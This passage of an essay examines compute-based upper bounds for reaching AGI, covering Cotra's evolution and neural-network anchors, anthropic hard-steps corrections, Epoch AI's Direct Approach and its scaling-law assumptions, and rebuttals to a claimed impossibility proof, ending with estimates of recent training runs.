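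Cotra says she spent less time on this estimate than on any other in her report, and that it might be too low. For instance, animals had ancestors with cells that were not quite neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals may take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She did not change the figure, partly because she also knew of ways engineers could do better than evolution and hoped the errors would roughly cancel.

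### The world around the neurons

Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolve. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that nobody can compute what a neuron does without knowing what reaches it from outside. Training the Go program AlphaGo likewise required tracking the board as well as running the network. Sempere does not know how detailed the simulated environment must be for intelligence to evolve. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, but simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere might require more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

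*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of such criticisms by Ahuja and Schmidt, estimates the computation needed to simulate these worlds. Running the hardware for one game of Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the computer behind one simulation of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Either would be negligible in a total of 10⁴¹, but a single game of Minecraft is too small to serve as the environment for 10²¹ worms.

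A fairer calculation appears in the online discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. One reader noted that if the neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a builder could use another 4 × 10²⁴ on the environment without noticeably changing the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives every 10-metre square about 10¹² FLOP/s, enough in the reader's view for a very detailed simulation of physics. Sempere replied that things move between squares, which makes them harder to simulate separately. The total also depends heavily on which animals need a detailed environment. It would rise by seven orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, if every worm needed the computing power of a modest graphics card, though the reader thought the worms did not matter that much.

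Cotra expected simulating the environment to take relatively little computation. She observed that programs that play video games take roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and she saw no reason why the computation needed for environments should grow faster than that needed for the agents inside them. If the two need about the same amount, including the environment doubles the total. Her expectation seems reasonable for current AI training, but it is harder to apply to a re-run of evolution, where other animals, parasites and the weather all affected which brains survived.

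The highest estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which counts atoms instead of neurons. Its reasoning is that brain activity makes a brain more capable during a lifetime, but evolution improves DNA through the survival or death of whole organisms. A failing heart can remove a genome from the population just as a bad decision can. The post allows 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, and a factor of 10⁶ for everything else, with one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. It gives the total as 10⁷⁰ operations, but these factors multiply to 10⁶⁰.

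One operation per atom per second is also far too few, as the post admits. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), which alone would raise the total to at least 10⁷⁵. But intelligence seems unlikely to depend on the position of every atom. To evolve intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom would expect better results from an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning, perhaps one as simple as a game or a set of theorems to prove, than from one that closely resembled nature.

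They are probably right, but a simpler world weakens the bound. The evolutionary estimate is credible because evolution has already produced general intelligence on the actual Earth. Nobody has seen general intelligence evolve in a world of theorems. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into the same difficulty. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that could have produced human intelligence, then gave up, partly because the answer would have relied on their guesses about what evolution needed rather than on what it did.

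### Sunlight as a limit

Another approach avoids counting organisms by asking how much computation the Earth had the energy for. In an argument that Ahuja and Schmidt describe, Ege Erdil starts from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, Landauer's principle allows about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year on that energy. He then makes four reductions:

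- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- four to five because real systems are much less efficient than the limit
- two to three because most of the energy plays no part in evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3

He settles on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. He uses the same figure in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and calls it big enough to be safe. The total is 10,000 times Cotra's and doesn't depend on how many worms there were. But only the energy budget and the reduction of two orders of magnitude for temperature are firm. The other reductions are judgements, and together they lower the result by eight to eleven orders of magnitude.

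Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit. A brain turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground, so they assumed all of the Earth's energy was converted at the brain's rate, or at the lower rate of the whole human body. They report upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

The method they describe does not produce these numbers. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10³³ joules. The product is 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times their result. Their figures must therefore include a large discount that they don't describe or contain a mistake. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft, and these bounds are not a good reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

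Ahuja and Schmidt point out a further limitation of all the energy-based estimates. These estimates put an upper limit on how much computing living things did, but even a reliable figure would leave out the computing needed to simulate the environment. Simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer uses much more energy to simulate the air around a falling leaf than the leaf uses in falling.

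| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Neurons, Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons, Shulman and Bostrom, from their stated factors | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Neurons, with a modest graphics card for every worm | 10⁴⁸ |
| All atoms, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected | 10⁶⁰ |
| Earth's energy, Erdil | 10⁴⁵ |
| Earth's energy at the brain's efficiency, Ahuja and Schmidt as reported | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
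| Earth's energy at the brain's efficiency, recalculated | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |

### Was evolution lucky?

Every figure in the table is for one run of evolution, on the assumption that one run is enough. Evolution did produce intelligence on Earth, but that may have been a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both scenarios, everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions needed for someone to make an observation influence what they observe. If the second scenario is true, someone who repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly get no further than animals.

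Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain two common rules with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How did the coin land?

According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who actually exist. Before seeing your room number, you consider heads and tails equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, the chance was only one in a hundred. So once you see that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101.

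The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before seeing your room number you consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect and leaves you at even odds.

The rules lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm any evidence to the contrary. Intelligence might still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but the extreme case is ruled out. Many people find this argument too easy. By the same rule, if someone gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves, they must be certain that they live in one. Under the self-sampling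 assumption, our existence favours neither easy nor hard evolution, so one has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

Octopuses, crows and elephants all became clever separately from us. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use. Selection effects guarantee only that intelligence appeared in our own line of descent, so abilities that appeared several times were probably not very hard to evolve, at least once there were nervous systems. But nervous systems themselves evolved only once, and so did human-level intelligence. Perhaps human-level intelligence would have evolved again if humans had not taken over the planet first, or perhaps the octopus's brain works in a way that evolution could never have built up to a human level.

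### Hard steps

Timing provides more evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares evolution to a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly all burglars fail. The few who succeed spend about the same time, on average, on each of the three hardest locks, because a burglar who spent long on any of them would not have finished. The time they have left over is also about as long, on average.

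A hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. Earth has about a billion years left before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If that is typical of the gap between hard steps, there can have been only a handful. Hanson calculated that if there had been seven, only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have reached it as early as Earth did. This rules out a history with hundreds of hard steps. It does not show how unlikely each step was, because where intelligent life did evolve, a step that normally takes 10 billion years looks the same as one that normally takes a trillion.

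If hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart, the change from apes to humans seems too quick to have been one. Erdil suggests that selection effects might not matter for AI at all if most of what makes intelligence general arose in the last few million years. Shulman and Bostrom more cautiously say that there was probably at most one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago. They are right to allow for one, because Hanson's model measures how long evolution waited for a step from the time the preceding steps were complete, which may have been long before the split.

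*Computation complexity of AGI design* uses this possibility. It supposes that human intelligence has an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part, which appeared by sheer luck in a chimp-like ancestor. Natural selection would then have quickly adapted the easy part to fit. On this theory, the luck came very late and produced the ability that an AI builder wants. The post gives no direct evidence for the hard part, but infers it from a conjecture that searching for general intelligence is exponentially hard. The timing of human evolution doesn't rule out such a part.

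### Correcting for luck

If only one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, simulating 10²⁰ planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the bound. Fewer might be enough, as a discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* explains, because simulated planets need not become uninhabitable and the builder can run one of them for longer.

Suppose intelligence takes N hard steps, one after another. The chance of completing them all in a period T grows as Tᴺ, as long as T is short compared with the time the steps normally take. With ten steps, running twice as long makes success about a thousand times as likely. Raising the chance from 10⁻²⁰ to about even therefore requires multiplying T by 10²⁰ᐟᴺ, which adds 20/N orders of magnitude to the computation.

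The figure of 10²⁰ planets comes from Hanson's model of how far apart civilisations that spread through space must be. One hard step would add 20 orders of magnitude to the compute estimate, three would add about 7, and ten would add 2. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and Erdil concludes that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. Adding six orders of magnitude to Cotra's total gives 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

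This estimate is useful if one accepts Hanson's model, but it isn't a guarantee. If intelligence arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, then even with ten hard steps the correction is 100 orders of magnitude. In an infinite universe, intelligence could be that rare and people would still exist. Erdil acknowledged that nothing apart from the model limits how rare intelligence might be in the calculation.

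The correction may also be too large. Evolution may have needed luck for some steps that programmers can skip, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, because programmers start with working computers. If all the hard steps came before the first neurons, a re-run that begins with neurons needs no correction.

### What an engineer could save

So far the adjustments have mostly raised the bound, but engineers could also do much better than natural selection, which did not select specifically for intelligence. A bigger brain takes more food and longer to grow, so in many environments it makes an animal less likely to leave offspring. Much of the selection was driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves.

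An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom propose a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, so that each small improvement is rewarded. Testing a creature might also take far less computation than simulating its brain for its whole life. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than the search required, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. Survival also often depended on chance, so an engineer could identify better brains in fewer trials by using a test less affected by luck.

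Nobody knows how much computing power all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Their factors give a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce the low end to 10⁹ FLOP/s, which an ordinary computer exceeds. A saving of 5 would reduce the high end to 10³⁹ FLOP/s, about 18 orders of magnitude above the largest data centre of 2026. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed.

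Reducing the computation needed to re-run evolution may require insight into what intelligence is, which the brute-force argument was supposed to do without. Shrinking the population is simple enough, but designing tests that lead step by step to general intelligence may require that insight. Anyone who deducts 25 orders of magnitude for clever design assumes that people will have a number of good ideas, and can no longer cite evolution as proof that the reduced procedure works.

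The evidence that evolution was wasteful is stronger than the evidence that anyone can re-run it with little computing power. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra notes that this is less than one second of evolutionary history, and that by this standard AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Training the language model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, or about two seconds of evolutionary history. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post concluded that the evolutionary figure had failed completely as a theory of AI progress. Erdil replied that nobody had offered it as a theory of AI progress, only as an upper bound.

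These systems needed much less computation to learn because their training was guided rather than blind. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes and tests which ones help. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates, for every adjustable number in the network at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error.

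## Scaling up a fixed learning method

Gradient descent adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, so developers no longer have to find a mind by chance. In modern AI, brute force usually means taking a type of network that people already know how to train, making it bigger, and training it on more data.

Researchers estimate how much compute it would take to reach AGI like this in two main ways. One bases the size of the network on the human brain. The other extrapolates from how fast language models' errors shrink as the models grow.

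### Cotra's neural-network anchors

The evolution anchor is one of six estimates in Cotra's report. Three others concern ordinary neural networks, and together they carry 65% of the weight in her forecast. All three use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI puts this at three or four words for a model that reads. Cotra expects a transformative model to need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 network designs.

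The number of data points needed depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough to work at human speed. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. She estimates from theory and experiments with smaller networks that a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P⁰·⁸ data points. For her central estimate, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

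The remaining factor, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is clear almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take years for a model that runs a company.

Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. Feedback takes about an hour, or 3,600 seconds. She supposes that the model is larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, has 3 × 10⁹ parameters, and uses 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had trained such a model by 2020.

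For a transformative model, she considers short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium horizons (up to 1.7 weeks) and long horizons (up to 32 years). The table lists these with her other anchors, in order of compute.

| Anchor | Typical horizon | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Chance that this or a less demanding anchor is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not specified | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
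| Short-horizon network | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | not specified | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The genome anchor assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network that small.

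Multiplying her central inputs for the three network anchors gives 2 × 10³², 2 × 10³⁵ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. These figures are 2 to 20 times her stated medians, possibly because she works with whole probability distributions instead of single values. The gap is small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons.

The last column matters most for the brute-force argument. Cotra is 80% confident that roughly 10³⁸ FLOP would be enough, a thousandth of the evolution anchor. She can see how someone might put the chance at only one in three, but not much lower. The bound would fail if gradient descent kept getting stuck on networks that no small change improves, or if the brain is far more powerful than she thinks. Her probabilities assume that the data and training environments exist, and even the short-horizon model would need about 700 million years of subjective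 experience.

### How long to wait for feedback

The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that people learn new skills from far less experience than networks do. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, whereas professional players practise for a few years. The language model GPT-3 processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Gradient descent had been in use for decades without needing much less data, so Cotra expected that researchers would have to train a network to develop a better way of learning within itself, which is called meta-learning. The human ability to learn quickly probably evolved through selection over whole lifetimes. If training has to work the same way, each data point could be months or years long.

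But people can often reward an action before its consequences arrive. Children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could observe the effect on their teeth at 50. A model might also do well enough without mastering the long-term part of a task. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It still beat strong human players because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

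Cotra used a simple model of training that mixes skills with different time horizons. Suppose 80% of the data concerns skills with a one-second horizon, 80% of the rest concerns skills with a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes. If the share at each stage is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. She had no measurement to show which share was closer to the truth.

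### From prediction errors to imitation

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, do without the brain. Their method, which they named the Direct Approach, asks how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's. It begins with a scaling law that a team at Google's DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of more than 400 language models:

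L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human text. It is the average, over all tokens (words or parts of words), of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Barnett and Besiroglu treat it as the unpredictability of human writing, since a sentence can usually continue in several ways and no model can determine which one the writer chose.

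Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a builder with a budget of C FLOP gets the lowest loss by increasing N in proportion to C⁰·⁴⁵ and D in proportion to C⁰·⁵⁵. The excess loss, L − E, then falls as C rises, with an exponent of

αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154

Ten times as much compute divides the excess loss by 10⁰·¹⁵⁴, or about 1.4, which is a cut of about 30%.

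Excess loss has a second meaning, which makes the method possible. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the human and the model each are to produce any given token. The judge starts at even odds. If the next token is twice as likely to come from the human, the odds in favour of the human double. On human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of L − E per token. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 2.2, so

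tokens needed ≈ 2.2/(L − E)

Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text the judge has to read.

Real judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human expert needs than the ideal judge. Nobody had measured it, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch AI, whose guesses centred on about 53.

They also need to decide how much of a model's output must be indistinguishable from a human expert's for the model to pass. For chess, they imagine a program that a grandmaster could distinguish from another grandmaster only after seeing 250 moves. Most games are shorter than that, so the program would pass in nearly every game. For transformative AI, Epoch AI chose the task of writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens. Its staff put the required length at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens,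 with a midpoint of about 21,000.

### A worked example

DeepMind's Chinchilla, the model built to test the scaling law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. By the fitted formula, its excess loss was about 0.25, so the ideal judge would need about 9 tokens to recognise its writing. A human expert with a slowdown of 53 would need nearly 500 tokens, or about a page.

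Reaching 21,000 tokens would require text about 45 times as long to pass. Since tenfold compute cuts the excess loss by only 30%, making the passing length ten times longer takes

1/0.154 ≈ 6.5 orders of magnitude

more compute. A factor of 45 is 1.65 orders of magnitude, so the model needs 1.65 × 6.5 ≈ 10.7 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The largest data centre of November 2026 would take about a million years.

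The result matches Cotra's median for medium horizons, although the two methods share almost no inputs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method could easily have given an answer millions of times higher or lower.

Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which simulates AI progress together with investment and the wider economy, uses a similar central estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson starts from Cotra's work and adds an order of magnitude because automating all cognitive work is harder than being transformative, so his estimate is not independent support for hers.

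### A soft and very wide bound

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result a soft upper bound. Copying people so well that an expert can't tell the difference should be enough to do their work, but it may be much more than the work requires. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves no human would make. Somebody may also find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less computing power than training a huge model to imitate it. The bound is soft because it is only as reliable as the scaling law and the two guesses about judges and text length.

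A tenfold error in either of those guesses changes the compute estimate by 6.5 orders of magnitude, because the same exponent applies as for a tenfold longer text. If the two errors are independent and the scaling law is exactly right, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution spans about 18 orders of magnitude, from below 10²⁶ FLOP to above 10⁴³. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

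Developers had already used amounts of compute in the lower part of that range without producing transformative AI, so Epoch AI shifted the distribution upwards in a later version of the model. It also moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, to turn an upper bound into a central estimate. This reduces a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³². The adjustment may be sensible for forecasting the most likely date, but nobody has argued that the lower figure would be enough.

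Unlike the evolution anchor, the Direct Approach can be improved with fairly simple experiments. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the volunteers' performance with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the whole method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and see how far its bounds exceed the compute needed to master those games.

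### Does indistinguishable mean competent?

The central premise of the Direct Approach is that a model is at least as competent as an expert if no judge can tell its work from the expert's. This is hard to deny if the judge can use any tool and take unlimited time, since the judge could then detect any incompetence.

The premise is weaker for a judge who only reads, because a paper reporting an invented experiment can look just like one reporting a real experiment. Most research also involves finding out something not yet in any text, and a model can learn to write up results without learning to get them. Barnett and Besiroglu's method is better for estimating when a model could reason coherently over the length of a paper than for estimating when it could do science.

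The loss also differs from the test, because it measures how well the model predicts text written by people, while the judge has to recognise text written by the model. A model can assign a reasonable probability to everything people write and still sometimes write things that no person would. The two measures of difference are nearly equal when the model is very close to human writing, but they can differ greatly before that. The formula also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text. In a proof, one false step can ruin everything after it while adding almost nothing to the average loss.

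Imitating what people already do is less of a limitation than it seems if AGI is defined as matching people. People learn unfamiliar skills and have new ideas, so a model that imitated them perfectly over long enough stretches would have to do so too. But such behaviour is rare in the training text, and most of the process behind it is never written down. A physicist's paper, for example, leaves out the months of failed attempts. A model could therefore greatly reduce its average loss without getting better at learning unfamiliar skills or having new ideas.

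### Far outside the fitted range

The worked example extends the scaling law to almost 11 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used. The best reason to trust this extrapolation is that similar laws have held across many orders of magnitude and for several kinds of data. But over so large a range, even small errors in the fitted constants matter. Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. A text ten times longer takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute with the fitted exponents, 7.8 if both are one standard deviation lower, and 5.6 if both are one standard deviation higher.

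In 2024, members of Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit from the data points in its published graph. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, they found that DeepMind's formula did not fit the points well, and that the precision DeepMind reported for its constants would have required about 600,000 training runs rather than 400 or so. The formula also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into Barnett and Besiroglu's calculation, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved earlier. This is consistent with treating the original estimate as an upper bound, but it also shows how much the bound depends on one curve.

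The constant E may be the weakest part of the extrapolation. E is the loss that this kind of network appears to approach, which might be slightly above the true unpredictability of human writing, for example because the network has a limited memory for earlier text. Even a small difference would matter, because the excess loss in the worked example has to fall to about 0.0055. If the difference were 0.01, the expert would always recognise the model within about 12,000 tokens, and no amount of compute would extend that to 21,000.

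### More text than people have written

According to the scaling law, the model in the worked example would train on about 10¹⁸ tokens, roughly 700,000 times as many as Chinchilla did. That is far more text than there is online. If all 8 billion people spoke 20,000 tokens a day and somebody recorded every word, collecting that many tokens would take about 17 years.

Extra compute can't make up for missing text under this law, because a larger network reduces only the term A/Nᵅ. Suppose a builder can find 10¹⁵ tokens. With the fitted values B = 411 and β = 0.28, the data term alone is

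411/(10¹⁵)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 0.026

Even an infinitely large network would have at least this much excess loss, and the human expert would recognise its writing after about 4,500 tokens, a little less than the length of an average paper. So 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is an upper bound only for a builder who also has the data. A builder might get further by reusing text, adding video or having models generate examples, but the law describes training on fresh text and can't be used to calculate how much any of these would help.

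### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Some cognitive scientists argue that no feasible amount of compute would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program of limited length that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. She may use any learning method, present or future, and the method may sometimes fail to find such a program.

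The proof compares her task with a problem that computer scientists know to be hard. In that problem, someone receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If that program did noticeably better than guessing, she would know that a short program predicts every label. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method can solve the known problem, so she can't have a fast learning method either. As situations become more complex, the resources she needs grow astronomically.

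Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the argument starts with examples of human behaviour, but its proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its outputs with a cryptographic code. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of the things no method can learn.

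The same reasoning would prove that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Both tasks are learnable because their data has a structure that suits some learning methods. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure; for example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess.

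Guerzhoy considers whether the proof might be repaired by using complicated algorithms that people can carry out with pen and paper, since some of these may be impossible to learn from their outputs alone. But the task may become easy if the training data includes the written steps. Without them, failure may be uninteresting, just as it doesn't count against an AI that it can't predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, because nobody can.

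Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Language models give further evidence against the claim, because van Rooij and colleagues require a learner to do only slightly better than chance. If the situation is a passage of text and the behaviour is the next word, even small language models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their result concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at one size doesn't refute it. But then the result implies no particular number of FLOP for situations of the size people face, so it can't serve as a lower bound on the compute for AGI. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn at any practical scale, for reasons that this proof doesn't capture.

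### Practice, and time to think

The Direct Approach counts only the compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs.

These methods, like any new method, can only lower an upper bound based on imitation. But an estimate of the lowered bound has to include the compute for reinforcement learning and for running the model, not just for pretraining.

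In 2020, Cotra described how breaking long tasks into short steps might save compute. People make long-term decisions partly by combining many short steps of reasoning. A developer could train a model to take the short steps well, let it chain thousands of them together, and then train it to produce the final answer directly. The improved model could then be used to repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way, by searching through possible moves and then training its network to predict the search results. In Cotra's terms, this turns a long-horizon task into a series of short-horizon tasks, and moving from her long-horizon anchor to her short-horizon anchor would reduce the compute required by seven orders of magnitude.

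This kind of training can also go beyond imitation, because a checker that verifies proofs or tests programs can reward solutions that no person has written. Each success provides new training data, so the shortage of human text matters less, at least for tasks where a computer can check the answer. For tasks that nobody can check quickly, the horizon problem returns. An hour of reading gives a model more than 10,000 words to compare with its predictions, but an hour on a single problem may show only whether the final answer was right.

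Letting a model think for longer moves part of the computation from training to running. A model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and thinks about a question for a subjective day performs about 10²¹ FLOP. The largest data centre could do this in one second, but ten million such questions would occupy it for almost four months. A system might therefore reach human level with less training compute than the Direct Approach suggests and still require too much compute to use widely.

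Whether these savings belong in the brute-force argument depends on how much people had to learn to achieve them. Reinforcement learning and search are old methods, but Cotra expected that using them to shorten horizons to a few minutes would take a lot of accumulated know-how, and thought this more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. A forecaster who holds the methods of 2020 fixed can't count on that know-how, so hardware has to supply the missing orders of magnitude.

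## What hardware can supply if algorithms stay fixed

Cotra's estimates for training a transformative neural network range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and her estimate for re-running evolution is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Whether hardware could supply that much computation without better algorithms depends on the size of current training runs and how long they can keep growing.

### The largest training runs so far

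AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so most figures are outside estimates. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, gives a newer estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is more than 50 million times the compute used to train OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, which took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

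The reported hardware is consistent with the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP for Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. To perform 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, each chip must have averaged about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The H100s that trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B averaged about 4 × 10¹⁴, judging by figures from Epoch AI. Astra's chips were a generation newer, so two or three times that speed is plausible.

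*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that a larger Anthropic run, postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculations below start from 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Where the growth comes from

Training compute grows fivefold a year. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year and hardware price-performance grows 1.49 times, which multiply to 5.2 and so account for all of that growth. In orders of magnitude, spending contributes 0.54 a year and better hardware 0.17, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending.

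Epoch AI estimates total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. If budgets had stayed flat, hardware improving by a factor of 1.49 a year would have supplied only about 11-fold growth over six years.

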